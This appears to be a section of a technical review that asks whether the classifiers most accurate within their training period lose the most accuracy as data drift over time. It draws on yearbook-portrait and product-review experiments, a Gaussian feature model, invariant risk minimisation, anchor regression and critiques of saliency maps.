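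The 1944 cutoff gives the clearest view of decay, because the models had learned the task by then and the upheaval of the 1960s and 1970s was still to come. The convolutional networks lost more points than the multilayer perceptrons, but the vision transformers lost more than either, although they started at a lower average accuracy (91.0%) than the convolutional networks (97.0%). The frozen encoders lost 21.4 points. The contrast between convolutional networks and perceptrons depends heavily on MLP-S, which started at only 65.8% and lost 7.9 points. The medium-sized perceptron started at 93.4% and lost 15.9 points, the same as the smallest convolutional network, which started at 95.0%. As a share of the margin, the vision transformers and MLP-S lost about half, while the other perceptrons and the convolutional networks lost about a third.

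The reviews support the argument better. The recurrent family's error rose more than the feed-forward family's from the 2014 cutoff, the early 2017 cutoff (0.134 against 0.087) and the early 2020 cutoff (0.094 against 0.073). The weighting flaw is unlikely to explain the difference in the averages either, because the two kinds of network improved by similar amounts with more data. Between the 2014 and 2017 cutoffs, starting error fell by 0.146 for the recurrent BiGRU-S and by 0.184 for the feed-forward FFN-S.

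There is even a true rank reversal at the 2014 cutoff, when the models had seen only half a year of reviews.

| Model, trained on the first half of 2014 | Starting error | Future error | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| TX-M (transformer) | 0.748 | 0.933 | 0.185 |
| TextCNN-S (convolutional) | 0.782 | 1.078 | 0.296 |
| BiGRU-S (recurrent) | 0.790 | 1.073 | 0.283 |
| FFN-S (feed-forward) | 0.907 | 1.023 | 0.116 |

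BiGRU-S began well ahead of FFN-S and ended behind it. This is the risk described in premise 4, and a company that chose BiGRU-S in 2014 and never retrained it would have regretted the choice. But the company would normally have chosen TX-M, which had both the lowest starting error of all 19 models and the lowest future error. The model with the lowest starting error also had the lowest future error for the 2017 and 2020 cutoffs, and came second for 2023. Over all cutoffs combined, the small transformer TX-S had the lowest future error. The recurrent networks did decay faster on this dataset, but this seldom made the model with the best held-out score a poor choice.

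### Older models and harder years

The gains after 1978 point to a problem that fixing the cutoff does not solve. A model's accuracy can change because the model is out of date or because the new cases are easier or harder for any model. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, argue that the usual gap between in-distribution and future accuracy mixes these two effects. They instead divide the old model's accuracy on a later period by the accuracy of a model trained on that period. The temporal adaptation score is the average of this ratio over the next few periods.

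Their portrait results show how much the choice of measure can matter. For a model trained around 1970, accuracy fell from about 99% within the training period to about 77% afterwards, yet the adaptation score was about 90%. Dividing 77 by 0.9 suggests that freshly trained models reached only about 86% on those later years. So roughly 13 of the 22 points lost reflect harder portraits, and 9 reflect the model's age.

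The ratio also has a weakness, because it does not subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. If the fresh model is 86% accurate, a model that guessed at random would still have a ratio of 58%. Measured above chance, the old model in this example kept about 76% of the fresh model's margin, compared with a ratio of 90%. Iovine and colleagues also cap the ratio at 1, which hides any cases where the old model was more accurate.

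They also propose two measures in units of time, which give different results on satellite images. The stability horizon is the number of years for which a model keeps a chosen fraction of a fresh model's accuracy, here 60%. It was 2.9 years for a method that combines contrastive learning with streaming updates and 5.1 years for ordinary fine-tuning, though their starting accuracies were similar, at 32.8% and 32.5%. The drift horizon is the time until cumulative changes from the model's own starting accuracy pass a threshold. It was almost the same for both methods, at 6.1 and 6.4 years. Because the drift horizon counts changes in either direction and doesn't compare the model with a fresh one, a run of harder or easier years can trigger it.

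In some fields, decay can be measured against an outside benchmark instead of a fresh model. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) tracked the yearly errors of three learned weather models beyond their training periods. All three did worst in 2020 and better in 2021 and 2022. The errors of HRES, a physics-based forecast, varied in a similar way, so the study attributes the pattern to how hard each year was to predict. The differences between the learned models and HRES did not grow consistently over time.

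A study of insurance claims shows most clearly how often the usual measure misleads. In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) trained models to predict diagnoses, procedures and abnormal laboratory results over the following three months. For each combination of outcome and year, they trained one model on the previous year and one on the current year, then tested both on the current year. They recorded a shift only if the newer model was clearly better, which happened in 98 of the 1,010 combinations.

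They then repeated the search with the usual measure, the drop in one model's performance from its own year to the next. This measure flagged 72 combinations, but the same-year comparison did not confirm 35 of them. It also missed 61 of the 98 shifts that the same-year comparison had found. One false alarm was for a blood-clotting test. The 2017 model did worse in 2018 than in 2017, but a model trained on 2018 data did about as badly. One missed shift was for colonoscopies in 2020, when the share of patients having one fell from 1.2% to 0.8%. The 2019 model's AUC rose in 2020, so the usual measure did not flag a shift, but a model trained on 2020 data did much better.

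A text model's score can rise over time and still fall behind that of a model retrained on newer data. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) call a fall in one model's score over time "deterioration" and the gain from retraining on newer data "temporal adaptation". The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. GloVe is an older set of fixed word vectors, used here with a recurrent network.

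| Task and model | Old model, first test | Old model, last test | Newer model, last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in tweets, RoBERTa | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Negative product reviews, RoBERTa | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Negative product reviews, GloVe | 44.9 | 42.8 | 64.7 |

The first row compares a model trained on tweets from 2014 with one trained on tweets from 2018, and the last test uses tweets from 2019. The older model's score rose ten points over four years but was still two points behind the newer model's. On the reviews, GloVe's score fell only about two points, but it ended 22 points behind its retrained version. RoBERTa, which was more accurate, also aged less, ending five points behind its retrained version.

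### Testing old and fresh models on the same year

A cleaner test of the argument would compare an old and a fresh model of the same architecture on the same later cases. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying changes in data, argues for this kind of comparison using pictures of wheat fields. Wheat heads are harder to detect where the plants grow more densely, so a detector trained in Europe might do worse in North America than in Europe even if one trained in North America would do no better there. Only comparing the two detectors on the same North American pictures can isolate the effect of the change.

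The drift matrix already contains a comparison of this kind. In the column for 1990, for instance, one entry comes from a model trained up to 1990 and others come from models with earlier cutoffs. But the comparison is unfair because training is cumulative, so the fresh model was also trained on more data. In the three-period example without drift, the fresh model scores 90% on the last period and the oldest model 50%, and this 40-point difference comes entirely from the amount of training data. Averaged over all pairs, the difference is 26.7 points for the fast learner and 13.3 for the slow one, twice the error in the original decay figures. The old and fresh models therefore need to be trained on equal amounts of data.

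Several studies of language have worked this way. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, fixed the test period, varied the training period and kept the training sets for each task about the same size. They compared each model's score with that of a model trained on data from the test period, and treated the difference as a kind of regret. Fitting a straight line to these differences gives the points lost for each year between the training and test periods. The loss was 7.72 F1 points a year for guessing a politician's party from a tweet and 0.26 for predicting the rating in a restaurant review. A yearly rate makes it easier to compare datasets that cover different spans of time.

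Measured decay also depends on how much recent text the "fresh" model was trained on. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of language models on equal amounts of text. One model's training text ended in September 2017, and the other's ran through 2018 and 2019, the test period. They compared the two month by month because some months had longer documents, which raised any model's error. The older model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word, was 6% higher than the fresh model's on one collection of news and 16% higher on another. But only 6.3% of the fresh model's training text came from the test period in the first collection, compared with 34.8% in the second. Lazaridou and colleagues think this contributed to the difference. Two datasets with the same drift could therefore appear to age at different rates because one fresh model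 was trained on a larger share of text from the test period.

For the portraits, a suitable experiment could train both networks on windows with the same number of pictures. The fresh network's window would end in the test year but exclude the test portraits, and the old network's would end ten years earlier. Using windows also avoids pooling all past data. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that such pooling dilutes recent trends, but that training only on new data discards what has remained stable.

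The age penalty is the fresh network's accuracy minus the old one's on the same portraits. If a fresh convolutional network scored 90% and an old one 80%, and a fresh perceptron scored 75% and an old one 70%, the penalties would be 10 and 5 points. Those are 25% and 20% of each fresh network's margin above chance (50%), so both measures would support premise 3. If the old perceptron scored 68% instead, its penalty would be 7 points but 28% of its margin, and the result would depend on the measure, as it does in the published averages. Choosing which old network to deploy is a separate question, answered by comparing the old networks' accuracies.

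Such an experiment would have to cover many test years. Agarwal and Nenkova warn against relying on one, noting that tweets became longer and contained more names after Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017. The experiment would also need more test portraits than a single year provides. With 38 portraits, the standard error is about five points, as large as many of the differences being measured. Pooling ten such years would reduce it to about 1.5 points. There are already enough reviews, with an average of 4,500 held out in each half-year.

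## When strong features would decay fastest: a simple model

The classifier that is most accurate today will fall behind its rivals only if its features weaken much more than theirs. We can calculate how much more with a small mathematical model that uses invented features. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, like the two classes of portrait. Each feature is a number with a higher average for one class than for the other, and normally distributed noise around each average. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, use a similar set-up, in which some features are fixed and others change, to analyse training methods meant to cope with such changes.

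### From strength to accuracy

Suppose feature j averages m_j in class +1 and −m_j in class −1, with noise that has standard deviation σ_j and is independent across features. The feature's strength, s_j = m_j/σ_j, measures how well it separates the classes relative to its noise. Dividing each feature by σ_j gives x_j = s_j·y + noise, where y is the class (+1 or −1) and the noise has standard deviation 1. The accuracy of the best linear classifier follows in five steps.

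1. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts +1 if the total is above zero. Observing x_j changes the log-odds of class +1 by 2·s_j·x_j, so the best weights are proportional to the strengths, and the total is T = Σ s_j·x_j.
2. For a member of class +1, x_j averages s_j, so T averages Σ s_j².
3. The noise in feature j adds s_j² to the variance of T. The variance is therefore also Σ s_j², and the standard deviation is S = √(Σ s_j²).
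4. The average of T lies S²/S = S standard deviations above zero. The classifier is right whenever T is positive, which happens with probability Φ(S), where Φ is the normal distribution function. By symmetry, the result for class −1 is the same.
5. After drift, feature j keeps a fraction r_j of its separation, while the classifier keeps its old weights. The average of T becomes Σ r_j·s_j² and its spread stays the same.

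The two accuracies are therefore:

- within the training period: Φ(S)
- after drift: Φ(Σ r_j·s_j² / S)

A feature is stable when r_j = 1, no longer carries information about the label when r_j = 0, and points to the wrong class when r_j < 0.

### A stable feature and a sharp one

Suppose a stable feature has strength 1 and a sharp one has strength 2. A classifier that uses both has S = √5 ≈ 2.24 and an accuracy of 98.7%. One that uses only the stable feature has an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84.1%, which stays the same over time. The table shows what happens as the sharp feature weakens. The last column gives the accuracy of a new classifier that uses both features with the best weights for the new period.

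| Sharp feature keeps | Old classifier, both features | Stable feature only | Fresh classifier, both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| all its strength | 98.7% | 84.1% | 98.7% |
| half | 91.0% | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 31% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 88.0% |
| none | 67.3% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| all of it, but reversed | 9.0% | 84.1% | 98.7% |

When the sharp feature keeps half its strength, the classifier that uses both features loses 7.7 points but is still almost seven points ahead of the one that uses only the stable feature, which loses nothing. The two perform equally well when the sharp feature keeps about 31% of its strength. If it keeps none, the classifier that uses both does worse, because it still gives the sharp feature, now pure noise, twice as much weight as the stable one.

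The last column separates the effect of the classifier's age from the effect of the period's difficulty. With the sharp feature at half strength, a fresh classifier would also lose 6.6 points, so the outdated weights account for only 1.1 points of the old classifier's loss. When the feature vanishes, they account for about 17.

Suppose instead that each feature keeps half its strength. The stronger classifier falls from 98.7% to 86.8%, a loss of 11.9 points, and the weaker one from 84.1% to 69.1%, a loss of 15.0. The more accurate classifier now loses fewer points, although both features weakened by the same proportion.

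### Conditions for faster decay and for rank reversal

The accuracy after drift can also be written as Φ(R·S), where R = Σ r_j·s_j² / Σ s_j² is the share of its overall strength that a classifier keeps. R is an average of the fractions r_j, weighted by s_j², so stronger features count for more. In the example, the sharp feature accounts for four-fifths of the average.

If R is the same for every classifier, their accuracy ranking cannot change. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) derives this result in a similar Gaussian setting. The number of points lost still depends on the starting accuracy. If R is one half, a classifier that starts at 69.1% loses 9.3 points and one that starts at 84.1% loses 15.0. The loss peaks at 16.1 points for a classifier that starts at about 91%, and is smaller for those that start higher. So over much of the range, more accurate classifiers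 lose more points even when R is the same for all of them. A trade-off beyond this arithmetic effect requires the leading classifier to have a lower R, which means that drift must affect the features that give it its lead more than it affects other features.

Converting each average accuracy into a value of S puts Holzinger and Colletti's portrait results on this scale. The convolutional network CNN-L kept 55% of its strength and the small perceptron MLP-S kept 62%. If CNN-L had also kept 62%, it would still have lost 11.2 of the 13.7 points it lost, but the other 2.5 or so could reflect more fragile features. Measuring the loss as a share of the margin above chance showed no such excess. The large vision transformer also kept only 55%, although its accuracy started at 68.3%, so R does not simply fall as accuracy rises. These figures are rough because the averages include early cutoffs at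 which no network had learned the task.

Rank reversal requires more, because the leader falls behind only if its S times its R is less than the same product for its rival. For a classifier that adds one feature to a stable feature of strength 1, the added feature must keep less than 1/(1 + S) of its strength.

| Strength of the added feature | Accuracy with both features | Share it must keep to stay level | Accuracy if it vanishes |
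|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 47% | 81.4% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 41% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 31% | 67.3% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 24% | 62.4% |

A stronger feature can lose more of its strength before the model would do better without it, because even a quarter of a large separation is useful. But it does more harm if it loses all of its strength. Strong features are therefore likely to help under moderate drift and hurt under severe drift.

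*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for linear regression. Adding an unstable feature lowers the error on data from the training distribution but, if the feature changes enough, raises it on later data. In this set-up, drift changes a feature's noise instead of its separation. In the two-feature example, the noise in the sharp feature would have to grow about 2.4 times before the ranks reversed. The paper also suggests, informally, that accuracies before and after a shift rise together when the shift is mild, that this relation disappears or turns negative as the shift grows, and that no classifier does well in extreme cases.

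Some well-known demonstrations use the most extreme kind of drift, in which a feature's relation to the label reverses. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a colour that agrees with the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test. As p rose from 0.5 to 0.98, training accuracy rose towards 99% and test accuracy fell to 14%, while a predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% on both. Raising p makes the colour more discriminative in training and also makes its relation to the label change more between training and test, so premise 2's link between strength and fragility is built into the simulation.

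Milder changes do less harm. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) used data with artificial correlations to test methods designed to carry over to new settings. These methods clearly outperformed ordinary training only when the correlation was so strong that the ordinarily trained model relied on it completely and did worse than chance once it flipped. Even then, they performed poorly compared with a model trained on data without the artificial correlation.

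### Why strong features might be fragile

Selection is one reason strong features would decay fastest. A feature's strength in a given period may be partly lasting and partly luck. Suppose strengths average 1 across the available features, and a share k of the variance between them is lasting, while the rest changes at random from period to period. If strengths are normally distributed, a feature with strength s now has an expected strength of 1 + k(s − 1) in the next period, which is regression to the mean. If k is one half, then on average a feature at 2 falls to 1.5, keeping 75% of its strength, while one at 1 stays there and one at 0.5 rises to 0.75. A classifier that relies on the strongest features of 1960 will tend to pick those that happened to be at a peak that year, which is a form of overfitting to a period.

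The effect has limits. Even with k = 0, a feature with strength 2 would fall to the average of 1 and keep half its strength, more than the 31% it needs to stay ahead in the example. And if strengths average zero, because most candidate features are useless and equally likely to point to either class, every feature is expected to keep the same fraction, k, so strong features fade no more in proportion than weak ones.

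Selection matters more if strength varies more widely among some kinds of feature than others. Imagine 1,000 steady features, whose strengths never change, and 1,000 fickle ones, whose strengths are redrawn at random each period. Strengths average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 1 among the steady features and 2 among the fickle ones. About 23 steady features and 159 fickle ones will have a strength above 2, so 87% of the strongest features will be fickle. Between 0 and 1, steady features outnumber fickle ones by 341 to 191. In this case, the most discriminative features are the most fragile. If the two standard deviations were swapped, 87% of the strongest features would be steady. Premise 2 therefore depends on which kind of feature reaches the highest strengths in a given dataset.

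People can also change the features that expose them, as spammers do when they avoid words that filters have learned to block. In the Gaussian model, reducing the separation of feature j by one unit of noise lowers the average total by s_j, so anyone trying to evade the classifier gains most by changing the feature with the largest weight. Reducing the sharp feature from 2 to 1 lowers accuracy from 98.7% to 91.0%, whereas reducing the stable one from 1 to 0 lowers it only to 96.3%.

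This makes strong features fragile, but the weaker classifier is no safer, because evaders respond to whatever classifier is in use. If the classifier used only the "stable" feature, evaders would change that feature instead, and the same one-unit change would reduce the classifier's accuracy to 50%. The weaker classifier is the better choice only if its feature is harder to change, for instance because changing it would cost a spammer money.

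A third possible reason is that a strong feature may depend on many temporary circumstances. Ties distinguished boys from girls well in 1955 portraits because boys dressed formally for them, girls did not wear ties, and photographers included the collar in the frame. If each circumstance has a 90% chance of lasting another decade, independently of the others, a feature that needs only one has a 90% chance of surviving the decade, and a feature that needs five has a 59% chance. Under this model, stronger features are more fragile only if they need more circumstances to hold at once. A feature with several independent causes, any one of which is enough, could be both strong and durable.

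### Why the strongest features might be stable

Other features are strong because they are part of what the label means. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) uses the example of telling cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most of camels show desert, so a network can do well by using the background and then fail on a cow on a beach. The animal's shape identifies a cow wherever it stands.

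Arjovsky and colleagues add that people label many datasets by looking at the inputs. If they all label them in nearly the same way, the relation between input and label will often be stable, and ordinary training has a good chance of learning it. The argument is strongest when some learnable rule makes no errors. That rule is right in every setting, so a network that reduces its training error towards zero may be moving towards it.

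The argument does not apply when the label comes from somewhere else. Arjovsky and colleagues mention an X-ray labeled with a biopsy result. Among Holzinger and Colletti's datasets, the argument fits the portraits better than the reviews. The portrait labels record how the students looked, but a reviewer's stars come from an experience with the product that the review may describe only partly. This may be one reason the reviews better supported the claim that accurate models decay faster, though two datasets are too few to establish this explanation.

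The less accurate of two classifiers may be the one that depends on the fragile feature. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that unstable cues are often simpler than the thing a network is meant to recognise, so training methods that favour simple solutions can favour those cues. A patch of green, for example, is easier to detect than the outline of a cow. In the Gaussian example, a classifier that used only the sharp feature would start at 97.7% accuracy, one percentage point below a classifier that used both features. If the sharp feature vanished, the first would fall to 50% but the second only to 67.3%, because the second gets its extra accuracy from a stable feature.

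### Giving up accuracy for stability

If a developer knew which features would fade, the simplest precaution would be to leave them out. Invariant risk minimisation, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, tries to discover them by comparing several sets of training data, which they call environments. These could be different places or different periods. The method looks for a representation of the input, a set of learned features, for which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. In practice, training minimises the sum of two terms:

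- the error, added up over all environments
- λ times a penalty, which is larger the more the final classifier differs from the best one for each environment

With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. A larger λ makes stability more important relative to accuracy. In the Gaussian model, a sharp feature that had strength 2 in one period and 1 in the next would need different weights in the two periods. The stable feature would need the same weight in both, so a strict version of the method would keep it and drop the sharp one.

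Leaving out a predictor because its best weight changes can make a model much less accurate today. In an example by Arjovsky and colleagues, Y equals a cause X₁ plus noise, and X₂ equals Y plus a little more noise. Both X₁ and the noise in Y have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in another. In a model that uses both predictors, the best weights on X₁ and X₂ are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. In a model that uses X₁ alone, the best weight is 1 in both environments. Their equations imply that in the first environment the mean squared error is 0.9 with both predictors and 10 with X₁ alone. If X₂ later became stuck at zero, the error with both predictors would rise to 18.3, while the error with X₁ alone would stay at 10.

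Arjovsky and colleagues also tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape could predict its label at most 75% of the time. They coloured the digits red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

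| Training | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

This is a rank reversal, and a classifier that was more accurate before the change is far less accurate after it. But the experiment's design favours this outcome, because flipping the labels made the defining feature less predictive than colour, and because colour's relationship with the label reversed instead of only weakening.

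A milder change could also have reversed the ranks here. Colour predicted the label better than shape in both training environments, so the best rule for the training images follows colour whenever the two disagree and makes no use of shape. That rule becomes less accurate than one based on shape once colour matches the label less than 75% of the time. In the Gaussian example, the sharp feature had to lose more than two-thirds of its strength before the ranks reversed, because the classifier also used the stable feature. The drift needed to reverse the ranks therefore depends on how much the leading classifier uses features that last.

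More data can narrow the difference between the methods. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) repeated the comparison on another version of the coloured digits. With 500 training images, ordinary training scored 69% on the shifted test, invariant risk minimisation 72% and a model that saw only grey images 82%. With 2,000 images, the scores were 90%, 91% and 93%. A plausible explanation is that the networks needed more images to learn the digits' shapes than their colours.

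The method can detect only changes that have already begun. Ties stayed common among men in the yearbooks into the late 1960s, so comparing earlier decades might have made ties look like a dependable feature shortly before they faded.

Changes in several unstable features can also cancel out. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, in the linear case, the number of environments must exceed the number of changing features to guarantee that the method excludes them all. Suppose the strength of ties falls from 2 in one period to 1 in the next, while that of hair length rises from 1 to 2. The sum of the two features has a strength of about 2.1 in both periods, so it looks stable, and a classifier based on it would be 98.3% accurate. If both strengths then fell to 0.5, its accuracy would drop to 76.0%. A third period in which the two changes did not cancel would have exposed the problem. For nonlinear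 networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a solution that looks almost perfectly invariant in training but behaves like an ordinarily trained model on data that differ enough from the training environments.

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) offers a compromise. It uses an anchor, a variable such as the period that records where differences in the training data come from. The method splits each prediction error into a part that the anchor can predict and a remainder, then minimises the average square of the remainder plus γ times the average square of the predictable part. With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. As γ grows, the method increasingly avoids errors that vary with the period.

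Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove, for linear systems, that this penalised error equals the largest expected error under a set of shifts. These shifts must act in the same directions as those in the training data, and γ limits their squared size relative to what the training data contain. Choosing γ therefore means choosing how much drift to prepare for. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe failing to prepare as a kind of overfitting to the training distribution that persists even with unlimited data. The overfitting to a period in the portrait example fits this description.

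In their main example, a hidden variable raises both the predictor X and the outcome Y, so X looks like a better guide to Y than its own effect would justify. The anchor moves X up or down by 1 in the training data. Their equations give these mean squared errors:

| Shift in X | Ordinary least squares (γ = 1) | Anchor regression (γ = 5) | Causal effect only (γ → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as in training | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
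| 1.8 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5.00 |

Ordinary least squares is best up to a shift of about 1.5. The causal effect alone, which is completely stable, is best only when the shift is very large, and anchor regression, a compromise between the two, is best in between. How well the causal effect protects against drift also depends on which variable shifts. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden variable instead of X, the causal effect alone did worse than ordinary least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift.

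A developer can make the same compromise in the Gaussian example by keeping the sharp feature but giving it less weight than would best fit the training data. The stable feature has a weight of 1 throughout.

| Weight on the sharp feature | Accuracy now | If it keeps half its strength | If it vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (best now) | 98.7% | 91.0% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 98.3% | 92.1% | 76.0% |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 91.0% | 81.4% |
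| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Halving the weight on the sharp feature lowers the held-out score by 0.4 points now, but makes it almost nine points higher than it would otherwise be if the feature vanishes. Dropping the feature lowers the score by 14.6 points now. Two classifiers can therefore have nearly the same held-out score now and very different scores after the feature vanishes, depending on how heavily they rely on it.

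## Whether a preference for local detail explains the decay

Holzinger and Colletti start from the premise that convolutional and residual networks are the most accurate within the training period because their design steers them towards small, sharp cues. They then attribute the networks' later loss of accuracy to those cues. If they are right, a network without this design should lose less accuracy over time than one that has it and starts out equally accurate.

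### How convolution produces local features

A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights, often three by three. At each position in the image, the network multiplies the nine pixels under the grid by the nine weights and adds up the results. If the weights are −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right, the sum is zero on an evenly lit cheek and large on the right-hand edge of a dark tie against a white shirt. The network learns these weights in training and reuses them at every position.

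A filter in the second layer works on the output of the first, so it draws on a 5 by 5 square of pixels. Most convolutional networks, including those in the portrait experiment, also shrink the grid between layers, for example by keeping only the largest of every four neighbouring values. If the grid shrinks this way after each layer, a unit in the third layer draws on an 18 by 18 square, which is more than half as wide as a 32-pixel portrait.

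In a multilayer perceptron, each first-layer unit has a separate weight for each of the portrait's 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels). A unit can still learn a local feature by setting most of its weights close to zero. In ordinary photographs, the perceptron would have to learn that feature again for every place the object might appear. But Holzinger and Colletti aligned the portraits, so eyes and collars are always in about the same place, and the perceptron needs to learn each cue only once.

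### What the saliency maps show

A gradient saliency map shows how much a slight change in each pixel would change the network's score for a class. Holzinger and Colletti made such maps for CNN-L, ResNet-S and MLP-L, with training cutoffs of 1950 and 1970, and averaged them over selected portraits from later years.

The convolutional network's map was scattered over the cheeks and mouth with the 1950 cutoff, but concentrated in two bright spots at the eyes with the 1970 cutoff. The residual network's map changed in the same direction but stayed more spread out across the middle of the face. The perceptron's map covered the whole frame, including the background, at both cutoffs. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the convolutional networks' precision makes them depend on details specific to the training period.

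The eyes would be a surprising source of the decay, because the best-documented changes in the portraits are in ties, suits and hair. Glasses, eyebrows and make-up may have changed too, but the study did not measure them. The tighter map also had no obvious link to faster decay. The convolutional networks lost accuracy after the 1944 cutoff and gained accuracy after the 1978 cutoff, though the periods following the two cutoffs also differed.

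Averaging across portraits may exaggerate how important the eyes are to the network. In aligned portraits, the eyes always fall on the same few pixels, so their contributions add up to a compact spot. The ends of the hair fall in different places on different people, so an average would blur them even if the network relied on them heavily.

### How far to trust the maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and separately trained networks on shuffled labels. A useful map should change in both cases. Plain gradients, the method used on the portraits, passed. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant that produces cleaner pictures, barely changed when the weights were randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency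 Maps* (2021) found that the test results depend on the data, and that guided backpropagation passes on tasks designed to control for this.

Adebayo and colleagues also showed that architecture alone can shape a map. In a network with one three-by-three filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which neighbouring filter positions are active. The gradient is constant across uniform areas and changes at edges, even when the filter's weights are random. This could explain some of the difference between the convolutional network's map and the perceptron's. Architecture cannot explain the change between 1950 and 1970, because it stayed the same, but the later network also had 20 more years of portraits to learn from.

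A method can pass these checks and still highlight the wrong pixels. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) ranked the pixels of each image by gradient, then trained one new network on only the top-ranked pixels and another on only the bottom-ranked ones. If gradients identify the useful pixels, the first network should be more accurate. For residual networks on two sets of photographs, it was less accurate whenever the images kept under 40% of their pixels. For perceptrons, the ranking worked on pictures of house numbers but was no better than a random one on pictures of clothing.

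Shah and colleagues traced one cause using images made of two blocks, a handwritten 0 or 1 and a meaningless pattern, stacked in random order. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradient maps highlighted both blocks, apparently because the digit was on top in some images and at the bottom in others. When the digit was always on top, the maps highlighted only the digit. This supports the portrait maps, at least for cues that stay in one place, such as the eyes.

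A network can use a larger area than a compact map highlights. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (2026) compared two kinds of map for a network that identifies hand signs, one confined tightly to the fingers and one covering the whole hand and a little beyond. When the network received only the region highlighted by the tighter map, its confidence fell by 97.4% on average, because that map had left out evidence the network needed. The convolutional portrait network might likewise depend on hair and collars as well as eyes.

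Saliency maps of later portraits have a further weakness, because the cue that failed may no longer be in the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch and then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Saliency maps of these mistakes could not reveal the patch, since the images did not contain it. Similarly, a map of a portrait of a man without a tie could not show whether the model had relied on ties.

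Researchers can still use maps to find unstable cues if they combine them systematically. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarised maps over many images and detected planted cues that appeared in only a small fraction of the images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and tests statistically whether the ranking differs between models. Applying this test to the portraits could establish whether convolutional networks give more weight to the eyes than perceptrons do.

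Even a perfect map would show only which pixels a network uses, not whether their relation to the label later changed. Measuring that change requires labelled portraits from both periods. One could train a classifier on only the eye region of portraits up to 1970, then test it on the same region of later portraits. If its accuracy held up, the eyes would not be the cue that became less reliable.

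### Local and non-local networks of similar accuracy

The published averages allow a more direct test. Each cell below gives a network's starting accuracy and the points it lost. The small networks have 75,000 to 98,000 parameters, the medium ones 400,000 to 545,000 and the large ones 2.1 to 2.2 million.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 69.4%, lost 7.1 | 85.7%, lost 12.7 | 84.9%, lost 12.2 |
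| Convolutional | 87.0%, lost 12.3 | 92.3%, lost 13.9 | 92.7%, lost 13.7 |
| Residual | 87.3%, lost 12.3 | 88.9%, lost 13.1 | 90.0%, lost 13.9 |
| Vision transformer | 74.2%, lost 9.6 | 76.2%, lost 10.1 | 68.3%, lost 8.0 |

The medium perceptron has no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels. Its accuracy started slightly below that of the small convolutional and residual networks and fell slightly more. It lost 36% of its margin above chance, compared with 33% for those networks.

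Across the 12 networks in the table, each extra point of starting accuracy goes with about a quarter of a point of extra decay. This estimate comes from a straight-line fit that is not in the paper. The correlation is 0.98, and no network is more than a point away from the line. Part of the relation is arithmetic, because a network further above chance has more points to lose. But if local features were especially fragile, the convolutional and residual networks, which are designed to find them, should decay more than the line predicts. They decay 0.1 points less on average.

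On the portraits, starting accuracy predicts decay very well, and a bias towards local features adds nothing to the prediction. Holzinger and Colletti concluded nearly the opposite, that the strength of the bias governs decay and that starting accuracy does not predict it.

Architecture does make a difference at the 1944 cutoff, but in the opposite direction from what we would expect if a preference for local detail explained the decay. The medium vision transformer, which has a much weaker preference for local structure than the small convolutional network, started at 92.6% and lost 21.2 points. The small convolutional network and the medium perceptron both started slightly higher, and each lost over five points less.

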